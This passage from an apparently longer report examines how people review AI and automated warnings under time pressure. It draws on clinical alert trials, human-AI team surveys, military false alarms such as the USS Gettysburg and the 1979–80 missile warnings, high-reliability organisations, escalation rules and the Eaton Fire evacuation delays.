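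None of these experiments tested a current general-purpose model as the adviser. They used scripted advice or narrow classifiers, and ChatGPT only wrote explanations. Qazi and colleagues (2025) came closer to current practice. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, six written cases with advice from the general-purpose model GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. These doctors scored about 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 85 per cent for the other half. Their training had therefore not protected them, although the study did not compare hurried doctors with unhurried ones.

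*Offloading Score* (2026) gave 20 programmers one hour and another 20 four hours to build a web application with any AI tools they liked. The study was meant to test a new measure of reliance, and its designers counted a higher score in the one-hour group as a sign that the measure worked. They assumed from earlier research that hurry increases reliance, so a higher score would be only weak evidence that it does so with current tools.

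### Alerts in emergency care

Trials in hospitals and ambulance services are more informative about emergencies because the decisions affect real patients. They also show that a machine can be better than people at detecting a danger without improving what people do.

In Copenhagen, Blomberg and colleagues (2021) tested software trained on recordings of past emergency calls to listen for signs of cardiac arrest. Over 16 months it flagged 5,242 calls, and the researchers decided at random whether the dispatcher would see each alert. Patients in 654 of these calls were in cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognised 93.1 per cent of these arrests with the alert and 90.5 per cent without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

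The software could help only a little, because dispatchers were already recognising nine out of ten of the arrests it flagged. A perfect response to every alert could have raised recognition by less than ten percentage points. Dispatchers also had reason to doubt the alerts, since only about one in eight was right. Even so, they missed 22 of the 318 arrests for which they saw an alert.

Across all calls, the software detected 85 per cent of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5 per cent for dispatchers without alerts. But it raised a false alarm on 2.6 per cent of the other calls, compared with 0.4 per cent for dispatchers. A dispatcher can ask the caller whether the patient is breathing, which software that only listens cannot do. An alert may work better if it prompts that question than if it presents a diagnosis for the dispatcher to accept.

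The clearest gain in speed came in stroke care, where the alert did not need anyone's approval. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues (2023) studied software that checks brain scans for a blocked large artery and messages the stroke team's phones within minutes. Four Houston-area hospitals switched it on one at a time, in random order. Among 243 patients who had a clot removed, the time from arrival to the procedure's start fell by about 11 minutes. The time to treatment with clot-dissolving drugs did not change.

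Specialists still read each scan and decided whether to operate. The software changed when they read it and let the team prepare while they did. A false alert would only have wasted some of the team's preparation. The hospitals introduced group messaging along with the detection software, so the trial cannot separate their effects. A simple message from a technician might have saved some of the same time.

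#### The sepsis comparison

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, can kill within hours or days. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS, a machine-learning system that monitored patient records in five American hospitals. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower, after statistical adjustment, when a clinician had confirmed the alert within three hours.

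It is tempting to read this as the benefit of a quick review, but clinicians chose which alerts to confirm. Suppose that the alert does nothing at all. There are 1,000 patients with obvious sepsis, of whom 10 per cent die, and 1,000 with confusing symptoms, of whom 20 per cent die. Clinicians quickly confirm 80 per cent of the obvious cases and 40 per cent of the confusing ones:

| | Obvious cases | Confusing cases | Deaths | Death rate |
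|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed quickly | 800 | 400 | 160 | 13.3% |
| Not confirmed quickly | 200 | 600 | 140 | 17.5% |

Patients with quick confirmation do better by 4.2 percentage points, even though the quick confirmation helped nobody. Adams and colleagues adjusted for how ill the patients were and for other facts in their records, but they could not adjust for what a doctor noticed at the bedside and never wrote down. A busy night could also delay both the confirmation and the rest of a patient's care. The system may well have saved lives, but this comparison cannot show how many.

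A later trial by Arabi and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem by introducing electronic sepsis alerts in random order across 45 wards of five Saudi hospitals. It followed about 60,000 patients. After adjustment, patients on wards with active alerts were about 15 per cent less likely to die in hospital within 90 days. The alerts used a simple fixed score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness, with no machine learning. The trial is good evidence for prompting staff to look at a patient, but it does not show that a more sophisticated detector would do better.

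Lin and colleagues (2024) tested a system that had learned from data to read heart tracings and warn doctors about patients at high risk of death. Among nearly 16,000 patients in two Taiwanese hospitals, 3.6 per cent died within 90 days when their doctors could receive warnings, compared with 4.3 per cent when they could not. The doctors had hours or days to respond and could order further tests, so they had much more time and information than a 30-second deadline would have allowed.

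### USS Gettysburg

On 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 fighter over the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. The cruiser also fired at a second fighter but missed. The aircraft were returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman, which the Gettysburg was protecting. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking the ships with drones and missiles, and the cruiser's crew mistook the fighters for anti-ship missiles.

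The ship used a version of Aegis, the combat system that the Vincennes had carried 36 years before. Aegis tracked the aircraft, but the captain decided to fire. The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, concluded that his decision was wrong given all the information available to him, but that conditions outside his control had made a mistake more likely. The ship had problems with the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft and with the link through which ships share radar tracks. It had also trained too little with the rest of the carrier's group, and the team around the captain did not help him recover an accurate picture of what was happening.

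An anti-ship missile flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour covers about 17 kilometres a minute, so one that appears 30 kilometres from a ship will reach it in less than two minutes. In that time, the ship's crew must identify the missile and decide whether to fire, early enough for their own missile to intercept it.

Because the identification equipment was faulty, a missing friendly signal was weaker evidence of a missile. A missile never sends a friendly signal. Suppose that working equipment misses the signal from 2 friendly aircraft in 100, and that faulty equipment misses half of them. A missile is then 50 times as likely as a friendly aircraft to show no signal on working equipment, but only twice as likely on faulty equipment. If one approaching object in 21 is a missile, a missing signal raises the chance of a missile to about 71 per cent with working equipment, but only to 9 per cent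 with faulty equipment. These figures are invented, and the chance of a missile was higher during an attack, but they show why a reviewer needs to know which instruments have failed before drawing conclusions from a missing signal.

The case for firing is that a captain who waits for certainty may lose the ship. The USS Stark did not fire in 1987, and 37 of its crew died. But the Gettysburg's captain was protecting a carrier whose aircraft had to come back and land. Others in the group knew whether any were due at that moment, and asking them would have been quick. It would not have required anyone to analyse the radar track again, only a working link to the carrier and a crew used to asking.

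### When the machine is the better judge

In one experiment on the same kind of hotel reviews that Haduong and Smith used, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent. People who had the AI's advice were right 69 per cent of the time, according to figures in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026). The advice made people much more accurate, but they still did worse than the AI alone. For every 100 reviews, they changed four more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

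People can improve on an AI's answers when they have knowledge that it lacks. In an experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people alone scored 81 per cent and the AI alone scored 73 per cent, but together they scored 90 per cent. The people were good enough at the task to recognise many of the AI's mistakes.

Both examples appear in the best-known survey of this research, which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published in 2024. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that, within these results, human involvement often reduced performance when the AI was already better than the people.

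One objection to the survey was that it covered the wrong kind of AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that most of the survey's experiments used simple classifiers and predated the leading language models. In October, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the survey for generative AI, with almost entirely new studies. Both surveys report the difference in performance in standard deviations.

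| | 2024 survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The newer survey has 1,955 results from 420 papers, but only 171 of them allowed the second comparison, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers themselves checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as sanity checks. Removing the outlying experiments reduced the shortfall from 0.35 to 0.20. The objection about old machines is therefore weaker than it was, although the results still differ widely between experiments.

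The comparison with "the better of the two" is also a hard test to pass, because the better one is chosen after the scores are known, and its score may be partly luck. During an emergency, nobody may know whether the person or the machine is better at the question being asked. A service that has tested both on its own past cases can know, and for that service the shortfall is a warning. Without such tests, a service should be slower to conclude that its reviewers are a hindrance.

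Doctors given access to an AI more accurate than they are have not always benefited from it. In a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, barely above the 74 per cent of those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points more than the doctors without it. However, the researchers had written its instructions carefully, and the cases were already neatly summarised, whereas a doctor in an emergency department has to find out the facts first.

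Making people answer before they see the advice is a common remedy for automation bias, but it can be the wrong one when the AI is more accurate than they are. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who had to record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds. They took no longer overall, whereas Swaroop and colleagues' timed participants took 14 seconds more per puzzle when they answered first. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so agreeing with it less often also led them to miss some correct answers.

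How much freedom a hurried reviewer has to change an answer should therefore depend on the measured records of both the reviewer and the machine. If a hospital finds that its software reads a certain scan better than a tired doctor with one minute, it could keep the software's reading unless the doctor can name a specific fault. That would reduce w and still let the doctor catch obvious errors, but it would also make some of the doctor's correct hunches harder to act on.

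### What a person can still catch

A reviewer who cannot judge the answer better than the machine may still notice that the machine used the wrong information, such as the old record at Minab. This takes less skill than a second analysis, but it usually requires information the machine did not have. For example, a doctor who reads only the software's summary of a patient is a poor check on it, but looking at the patient's wristband may show that the summary belongs to someone else.

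People can also sometimes quickly recognise a case unlike those the AI was trained on, where it is more likely to be wrong. Johnson's AI was right on 90 per cent of images like those in its training data, but on only 69 per cent when the creatures stood in more varied positions. The AI in the pathology experiment was trained on one collection of breast cancer images, and it made large errors on many images from other collections, which included colon cancer. A pathologist can recognise colon tissue almost at once, but this helps only if the screen shows what the AI was trained on. Without this information, the reviewer has to judge the estimate itself, which is harder.

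A case can also be familiar to both the reviewer and the machine and still mislead them. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) found that the same 28 experts gave the AI's figure more weight when it was close to their own mistaken estimate. Time pressure weakened this effect but increased reliance on the AI overall. Agreement between a hurried reviewer and a machine is therefore a poor reason to skip checking the inputs.

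Last, a hurried reviewer can look for an action out of proportion to the evidence, such as boarding the Chinese ship because of one chatbot's answer. Experts may be fairly good at this. The AI hardly swayed the veterinary radiologists on findings that could threaten an animal's life, although it influenced them on others. Johnson's participants relied more on the AI when they thought a disease was deadly, but they had learned the task from a short tutorial and had no experience to draw on.

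The newer survey, by Vaccaro and colleagues, offers some support for giving the person a separate job. It found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task than where they did not. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this finding as a hypothesis because they tested many such patterns without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments differed in other ways. None of the experiments described here compared hurried reviewers who had to approve an estimate with others who checked only its inputs, its scope and the proposed action. An emergency service could run that comparison under the same time limit, using past cases with known outcomes, including some that the AI actually got wrong.

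## Who decides: escalation in high-reliability organisations

Escalation means passing a decision to someone with more authority or expertise. It can bring in facts that the person at the screen lacks, but it takes time. A reviewer can finish a check in two minutes and still miss the deadline while waiting for permission to act. During the Fukushima disaster, the prime minister took more than an hour to declare an emergency after a minister brought him the declaration.

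In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that run hazardous operations with very few serious accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations. Their main cases were US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a Californian electricity company.

### Authority on a flight deck

An aircraft carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but its crew sets much of it aside during flight operations. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) found that events on deck moved too fast for appeals up the chain of command. Even the lowest-ranked sailor on deck can halt flight operations, and must do so if they see a danger. Superiors may criticise the decision later, but they do not punish the sailor for being wrong.

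For example, when an aircraft lands on a carrier, its hook catches a steel cable stretched across the deck, and four machines below control how hard the cables pull. The crew set the machines for the aircraft's weight. Too heavy a setting can make the cable tear the hook off, and too light a setting can let the aircraft roll off the end of the deck.

1. The crew identify the approaching aircraft and its weight.
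2. Four teams in separate compartments set the machines by hand.
3. Staff in the control tower and the landing signal officer, who guides the pilot from the deck, repeat the settings aloud.
4. As many as a dozen people around the ship listen in. Experienced listeners react only when something differs from what they expect.
5. If anything is wrong, the landing signal officer waves the pilot off, and the aircraft circles and tries again.

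By April 1987 the USS Enterprise had handled 250,000 such landings, which took about a million settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting. Rochlin and colleagues estimated the rate of serious uncorrected errors across the fleet at about one in a million. The Navy did not record errors that somebody corrected in time, so nobody knows how many the listeners caught.

A dozen inattentive listeners might be enough to catch most wrong settings. If each would notice an error only 30 per cent of the time, and they notice independently, together they will catch about 99 per cent of errors. That falls to about 79 per cent if one error in five starts with a mistake that misleads them all, such as a wrong aircraft type. Their false alarms also add up. If each wrongly stops one landing in a thousand, together they stop about twelve in a thousand, which is acceptable because a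 pilot who has to circle usually loses only a few minutes.

La Porte and Consolini (1991) described three ways high-reliability organisations work. In quiet periods, staff follow rank and written procedure. When the pace rises, authority moves to whoever has the relevant skill, and in a recognised emergency everyone takes up a rehearsed role. At air traffic control centres, for example, colleagues gathered behind a controller whose sector had become busy and watched for aircraft that might come too close. Supervisors offered help but gave few orders, because the controller had the best picture of the traffic.

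The electricity company's nuclear plant at Diablo Canyon worked more slowly. Paul Schulman (1993) found that its operators, engineers and maintenance staff held different views of what could go wrong, and that the plant benefited from having them argue before acting.

Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (1999), in *Organizing for High Reliability*, attributed such results to shared habits of attention, which they called collective mindfulness. In a later book, Weick and Sutcliffe named one of these habits "deference to expertise", which means that decisions go to the person who knows most about the problem at hand. That person may not be the most senior or the most experienced.

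With an AI estimate, it can be hard to say who has the most relevant knowledge. A fire captain knows the valley and the wind, while an engineer somewhere else knows that the forecasting model does badly in steep terrain. Giving the captain the decision works only if the captain also learns what the engineer knows, through an on-screen warning or a phone call.

The carriers' methods also took a lot of practice. Rochlin and colleagues followed one ship whose training before deployment had been cut by two weeks to save money, and saw higher risks to its crew and equipment. *Organizing for Reliability* acknowledges that the original studies covered only parts of each organisation, and a flight deck may not be typical of its ship. Soule notes in *HRO 15a Beyond Weick and Sutcliffe* that the studies left out the carriers' propulsion plants and nuclear maintenance, where he had worked.

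People who have a right to object do not always use it. In February 2001 the submarine USS Greeneville surfaced beneath a Japanese training ship and sank it, killing nine people. APSF (2003), the newsletter of an American anaesthesia safety foundation, reports that the sonar operator and a technician did not question their commander, although their jobs required it.

### Building a command at a fire

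The crews at a large fire may never have met, unlike a carrier's crew, which trains together for months. Californian fire services developed the incident command system after the 1970 wildfires, when agencies had struggled to work together. The first officer to arrive takes command, whatever their rank. As the fire grows, that officer puts others in charge of operations, planning or supplies, and each supervises roughly three to seven people. A more senior officer can take over after a briefing but does not have to.

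Bigley and Roberts (2001) studied a large fire department in California and found that its crews changed this structure throughout an incident:

- They added posts as the fire grew and removed them as it shrank.
- People switched roles when the work changed.
- Authority over a particular decision could move to a specialist of lower rank, for example someone trained in hazardous chemicals, while the commander stayed responsible for the whole incident.
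- When a plan failed, crews pulled back and started again with a new one, such as containing a fire from outside after failing to put it out from within.

Firefighters could also improvise, as long as their actions served the commander's plan and others knew about them. A crew that breaks a wall without telling anyone may feed air to the fire and endanger colleagues on the other side.

This evidence comes from one department and describes how the system works there, but doesn't compare it with an alternative. Buck, Trainor and Aguirre (2006) examined the system's use in disasters and concluded that it works best among people who have trained in it and know one another, and less well with volunteers and agencies outside that community. A town that adopts the organisation chart without the joint training can therefore expect less from the system.

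The system's first rule, that somebody is in command from the first minute, is still useful to anyone who receives an unreviewed estimate. If a forecast of the fire's path arrives before the chief does, the captain on the scene can already act on it.

### How commanders recognise a situation

That captain has no time to compare several plans, and experienced commanders rarely compare them anyway. In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed 26 fire commanders, who averaged 23 years of experience, about 156 decisions they had made. In about 80 per cent of those decisions, the commanders recognised a familiar kind of situation and thought of a suitable action without weighing it against others.

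In Klein's account, a commander who recognises a situation knows which signs matter, what should happen next, what is achievable and what action usually works. The commander then imagines carrying out that action. If they expect it to fail, they adjust it or consider the next one that comes to mind, and they go ahead with the first that seems workable. If events don't unfold as expected, they reassess the situation.

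One lieutenant led his crew into a house to fight what looked like a small kitchen fire. The water had little effect, the living room was hotter than it should have been, and the fire was oddly quiet. He ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor they had been standing on collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he had not known about. He credited a sixth sense, and the explanation based on heat and noise came out only when Klein's team questioned him. A weakness of this interview method is that people who describe a decision long afterwards may give reasons they did not have at the time.

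Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, expected to disagree with Klein. In a joint paper in 2009, they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must offer signs regularly linked to what happens next, and the expert must have had enough practice, with clear feedback, to learn them. A fire commander can often meet both conditions, but someone who forecasts political events years ahead meets neither. Kahneman and Klein added that the expert's confidence is a poor guide, since people can feel sure without having learned anything real.

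An expert may meet the conditions for only some parts of a job. A commander who has attended 500 fires has reason to trust a hunch about smoke, but if the brigade began using AI forecasts last month, he has had almost no chance to learn when the forecasts are wrong. Comparing saved forecasts with what the fires did would give him that chance.

### Three conferences for missile warning

American missile warning in 1979 and 1980 combined a machine's estimate with a formal procedure for escalation. Hart and Goldwater describe three telephone conferences, each with more senior members than the last:

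- In a missile display conference, duty officers at four command posts compared their data. It ended when NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat.
- A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and could order first steps to protect the forces.
- A missile attack conference would have brought in the president. By October 1980 nobody had ever called one.

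Nearly all conferences took place at the lowest level. In the eighteen months to June 1980, officers at that level held 3,703 routine conferences, nearly seven a day, as well as those on possible threats. This gave them the practice that Kahneman and Klein require, but only with harmless events.

The table shows how far each of the three main alarms went.

| | 9 November 1979 | 3 June 1980 | 6 June 1980 |
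|---|---|---|---|
| Displays | A mass attack, at several command posts | 2 missiles, then 200, at Strategic Air Command; other numbers later at the Pentagon | 2,000 at Strategic Air Command; 6 at the Pentagon |
| Cause | Simulated data on live screens | Faulty chip | The same fault |
| Highest conference | Threat assessment | Threat assessment | Missile display |
| Satellites and radars | No attack | No attack | No attack |
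| Forces readied | Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off | Bomber crews started engines; a command aircraft took off in the Pacific | Bomber crews started engines |

In November 1979, test software simulating a Soviet attack somehow fed the live displays. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to a National Security Archive headline. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that the pattern matched an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. Officers could not dismiss it as nonsense, as they could the numbers that kept changing on the displays in June 1980, so they had to find out whether the satellites and radars had detected anything.

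NORAD's officers later told Senator Hart that they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start. Kimball (2019) writes that American bomber and missile forces nevertheless went on full alert. The airborne command post, intended for the president to direct a war, took off without him on board.

The best-known story about these alarms is less certain. In Robert Gates's memoir, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a call at three in the morning reporting 250 missiles, then a second reporting 2,200. He waited for confirmation before waking the president, and learned from a third call that the alarm was false. Gates places this in November 1979 and Kimball in June 1980. If it happened roughly as Gates tells it, Brzezinski delayed escalating for a few minutes so that a check could finish.

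The June alarms are better documented. *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown's memo to Carter, says bomber crews got the order to start their engines less than two minutes after the first false display. The Pentagon's screens stayed clear for another ten minutes or so, then began to show missiles too. The duty officer there called a display conference and then raised it to a threat assessment conference.

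According to Hart and Goldwater, the officer called the higher conference to end the incident and make sure that everyone knew there was no threat. But the call automatically led Pacific Command to prepare its own command aircraft, which took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was coming. The procedure gave the officer no way to tell more senior people there was no threat without also moving forces. Any organisation that attaches automatic actions to its levels of escalation can have this problem, and can avoid it by letting staff call a senior person without triggering those actions.

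The fault returned three days later. A software change meant to catch it failed, and the bomber crews started their engines again. This time NORAD immediately said it had no confidence in the displays, the matter went no further than the lowest-level conference, and the Pacific aircraft stayed on the ground. By then the command centres had opened a permanent voice line for identifying false displays. Later that month, according to a Pacific Command history published by the National Security Archive, the Joint Chiefs ordered commanders not to move forces on computer-generated warnings unless data directly from the sensors confirmed the threat.

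Hart and Goldwater also recommended separating the people who judge whether an attack is under way from those who respond to it. They admitted that hardly anyone had studied the question formally, though everyone they asked favoured the separation. It seems sensible for AI estimates as well, because a commander who has started preparing to act has a motive to believe the warning.

Handling a false alarm at a low level also has a drawback. After the false alarm of November 1979, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter about the "tremendous danger". He was especially worried by press reports that America's top leaders had not known about the alarm at the time. To Moscow, it looked as though nobody in charge was watching, even though Washington could see the same handling as proof that its duty officers were competent.

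### What Petrov decided

In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov's job was to report what the new warning satellites detected. The computer rated its warning of five missiles as highly reliable, but he phoned his superiors to say it was a false alarm. The probable cause was sunlight reflected from high clouds.

Petrov said later that he had been only about half sure. Most of the detailed account comes from interviews he gave years later. It is also unclear how much depended on him. In 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations stated that no single officer could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because a decision to retaliate needed confirmation from several systems. The Russian government had reason to describe its safeguards as sound, but the objection is fair, because the claim that Petrov averted a nuclear strike assumes that everyone above him would have accepted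 the computer's report.

Petrov did escalate, in the sense that his superiors heard about the alarm within minutes, and he added his own assessment. He was an engineer who knew the satellites' weaknesses, so an officer further up who received only "five missiles, high reliability" would have known less than he did. Similarly, a dispatcher who passes on an AI alert should include what they think of it and why.

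Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for gaps in his log. A sailor who stopped a landing on an American carrier would have been treated better. The next officer to hold Petrov's post may have concluded that using his own judgment could get him into trouble.

### The critics and the replies

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however good their staff are. Such a system is complex, so its parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can stop it. People on the spot need the freedom to work out what is happening because the system is complex, but everyone also needs to carry out a central plan immediately because it is tightly coupled. Perrow thought that no organisation could meet both needs.

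La Porte and Consolini argue that high-reliability organisations change from one way of working to another as the pace rises. Karl Weick argued in 1987 that shared training lets people act separately on the same assumptions, so a decision made on deck is likely to be the one the captain would have made. Both answers are good for events the crew has practised but weaker for an event that nobody recognises, because people may disagree about which way of working applies.

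An organisation can also loosen the coupling. Rochlin and colleagues note that air traffic controllers keep aircraft five miles apart, a deliberately wide margin that gives them time to notice and correct a mistake. Adding slack like this, where possible, may help more than refining the rules on who decides.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested both schools against the record of American nuclear weapons and mostly agreed with Perrow. His most telling evidence is an error that happened twice. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile launched from Cuba towards Florida. A test tape had been running just as a satellite came over the horizon, and the operators had mistaken the simulation for an attack. In 1979, simulated data reached NORAD's live screens again.

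Sagan argues that organisations learn badly from such events because the people who report them also have to answer for them. Officials in 1980 focused on a 46-cent chip. Yet before the November alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing and had been refused for lack of money. It got one only after the alarm. GAO's 1981 report, *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, blamed the system's wider shortcomings on poor management and unsuitable computers. Another critic, Bruce Blair, thought that war plans drawn up in the late 1970s had weakened the safeguards by allowing the United States to launch its missiles before any Soviet warhead had landed.

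La Porte replied in 1994 that nobody held the theory Sagan had criticised. He wrote that the Berkeley group had asked how certain organisations worked so well, and had never claimed that good organisation could rule out accidents. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it means the research does not support the stronger claim that many managers have taken from it.

The record of accidents cannot settle the dispute, because a false alarm that ends harmlessly is evidence both of a technical failure and of people handling it correctly. However, two simulations mistaken for attacks, seventeen years apart, support Sagan's doubts about how well organisations learn. Escalation went less far on 6 June, three days after the first alarm, which suggests that an organisation can correct its procedures quickly while the event is fresh, even if its engineers have not yet fixed the fault.

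Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) raises a different worry. On 14 April 1994, two American fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. About eight minutes passed between the first radar contact and the shootdown. An American radar aircraft with a large crew was controlling the area and had been in contact with the helicopters earlier, but nobody aboard it warned the fighter pilots.

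Snook found that each group had slipped into habits that suited its own work. The helicopter crews had been using the wrong identification code for the area and were on a different radio frequency from the fighters. No one aboard the radar aircraft was clearly responsible for tracking helicopters. Snook called this process practical drift. The groups seldom depended on one another, so these habits did no harm for years, until the few minutes when the groups had to rely on each other.

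This undermines the argument from the dozen listeners on a carrier, because many people watching the same thing may each assume that somebody else will speak. Rochlin and colleagues partly answer this concern by noting that carrier crews change so fast that new officers keep questioning how experienced crew members do things, which slows drift. Even so, *Organizing for Reliability* describes a gun drill in which one soldier seemed to have no purpose until a First World War veteran explained that he was holding the horses. It concludes that high-reliability organisations probably have similar leftover practices. Drills that bring separate groups together are the most likely way to find dangerous habits, since each group's habits look sensible to its own members.

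### Sending a decision up or down

Waiting for a more expert decision-maker is worthwhile only for a limited time. Suppose the person on duty would act on 85 per cent of real dangers and a senior officer on 95 per cent. Counting only real dangers, escalation is better if more than about 89 per cent of the benefit of acting remains when the senior officer answers. If that benefit falls steadily to nothing over two hours, escalation is better only if the senior officer answers within about 12 minutes. A longer wait can be justified if false alarms do serious harm and the senior officer is better at rejecting them.

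Escalation also works only if the senior officer answers the telephone. If a decision must pass through three people, and each answers in time in 90 per cent of cases, all three answer in time in only about 73 per cent.

| | Leave it to the person on the spot | Send it up |
|---|---|---|
| Faster when | That person can see the relevant facts | The senior person is already on an open line |
| Safer when | A mistake is easy to undo and delay does most of the harm | A mistake is irreversible, or the facts are spread across several places |
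| Needed first | Practice with feedback, a written limit on what they may do, and no punishment for an honest false alarm | A named deputy, a deadline for the answer, and access to the original data |

An organisation can let more people stop an action than start one. On an aircraft carrier, any sailor can stop a landing, but launching an attack needs orders from far up the chain of command. The same division suits AI systems. A junior employee can have the power to stop a system that is sending messages or moving money, while an armed boarding needs approval from several people with separate information. In a few cases, such as when software controls a patient's ventilator, stopping is itself dangerous, so the power to stop also needs a limit.

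When a decision has to be escalated, staff can save time by calling early. A nuclear plant has 15 minutes to classify an emergency, so a shift manager who waits until the fourteenth to call an expert leaves too little time for the expert to help. An organisation can require a call as soon as an alert arrives, and let the person on duty act if no answer comes by an agreed time.

Delegation takes longer to prepare because it depends on what people have practised. Staff who have never stopped a system in a drill may hesitate in a real emergency, especially if a manager is watching. A drill can include a wrong estimate and a senior officer who insists it is right, so that junior staff can practise objecting.

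## Issuing and cancelling public warnings

After someone decides to warn the public, people still have to receive the warning and be convinced to act on it. Automatic earthquake alerts skip most of the steps between the decision and the public's response, but a fire or flood warning usually goes through all of them, and each can take minutes that nobody planned for.

| Step | What uses up the minutes |
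|---|---|
| Detection | Darkness or smoke hides the danger, or a sensor reports only every 15 minutes |
| Verification | The person who could confirm the report does not answer the phone |
| Approval | Staff are unsure who may order a warning |
| Drafting | Someone has to write the text and look up which zones to include |
| Sending | The commander at the scene has to ring a colleague who has the software |
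| Receipt | Phones are off, out of range or signed up to a different service |
| Response | People look for confirmation before they leave |

The last step, people acting on the warning, can take as long as the others. People who get a warning often look outside, ring relatives and search for a second source before they act, which researchers call milling. Including the sender, the place, the danger and the action to take in the message tends to shorten this delay, because people then have less to look up.

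### West Altadena

The Eaton Fire started at about 6:15 p.m. on 7 January 2025 in the mountains above Altadena, a community north of Pasadena in Los Angeles County. Of the 19 people it killed, 18 lived in western Altadena, according to *Rep. Chu Statement on Attorney General Bonta's Civil Rights Investigation* (2026). The first evacuation orders went out at 7:26 p.m. and covered areas east of Lake Avenue, a north-south street. People west of it got no order until 3:25 a.m.

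Commanders at the fire's command post decided which zones to evacuate. A representative of the county's Office of Emergency Management worked beside them and passed the zones to colleagues at an operations centre, who prepared and sent the alerts. High winds had grounded all aircraft at 6:45 p.m., so the commanders could not see where the fire was going in the mountains. The table shows what happened west of Lake Avenue.

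| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 10:50 p.m. | Emergency callers report fires, at addresses that do not appear in the later damage records |
| 11:49 p.m. | A fire battalion chief reports a building on fire |
| 12:55 a.m. | A house burns, the first that the damage records confirm |
| About 1:00 a.m. | Sheriff's deputies start moving people out of some streets |
| 2:18 a.m. | Commanders hear on the radio that the fire is moving west, and start choosing zones |
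| About 3:00 a.m. | The zones reach the operations centre |
| 3:25 a.m. | The evacuation orders go out |
| After 5:00 a.m. | The main fire front crosses Lake Avenue |

Two and a half hours passed between the first confirmed house fire and the orders. The longest delay, 83 minutes, came before commanders began to consider an order. They then spent 42 minutes, until 3:00, choosing the zones and passing them on, and the operations centre took another 25 minutes to send the alerts.

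Two reviews differ on whether the commanders missed an earlier chance. Los Angeles County hired the consultancy McChrystal Group within weeks of the fire. Fire department field staff told the consultancy that shortly before midnight they had suggested evacuating the foothills of Altadena as far west as La Cañada. The commanders did not remember this, according to the county's extract from the review. In January 2026, at the fire department's request, the county hired a second firm, Citygate, which could not confirm that anyone had made the suggestion (Los Angeles County, *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts*, 2026).

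Citygate relied partly on phone records. At 11:24 p.m. the operations chief called the incident commander and they spoke for six minutes. The operations chief then sent a text naming two zones in Sierra Madre, on the eastern side of the fire, followed by the words "All along the foothill". Citygate concluded that the call had been about Sierra Madre, because homes were burning there and other messages at that hour also focused on it. This is plausible, but the texts do not show everything the two said on the call, and "all along the foothill" could also fit what the field staff remembered.

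Citygate found "no failure by Incident Command" to order an evacuation sooner, noting that the orders went out before the main fire front reached Lake Avenue. But embers and fallen power lines had been starting fires ahead of the front for hours, putting residents in danger before it arrived. The emergency services also already had this information, since deputies were moving people out by 1:00 a.m. The operations chief was best placed to put it together, but was dealing with about 30 building fires between 1:00 and 2:00 a.m., or one new request every two minutes.

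This makes the delay look more like a fault in the organisation than a mistake by one commander. Citygate recommends appointing a specialist at the start of such a fire whose only duty is to monitor whether the strategy is working. A trigger might have done the same job with fewer resources. If the county had agreed in advance to issue an evacuation warning for any zone with one confirmed house fire, people in that zone could have received a message soon after 12:55. A warning, unlike an order, only advises people to get ready, so commanders could have withdrawn or upgraded it later. It would still have put more cars on the roads that evacuees from the east were using.

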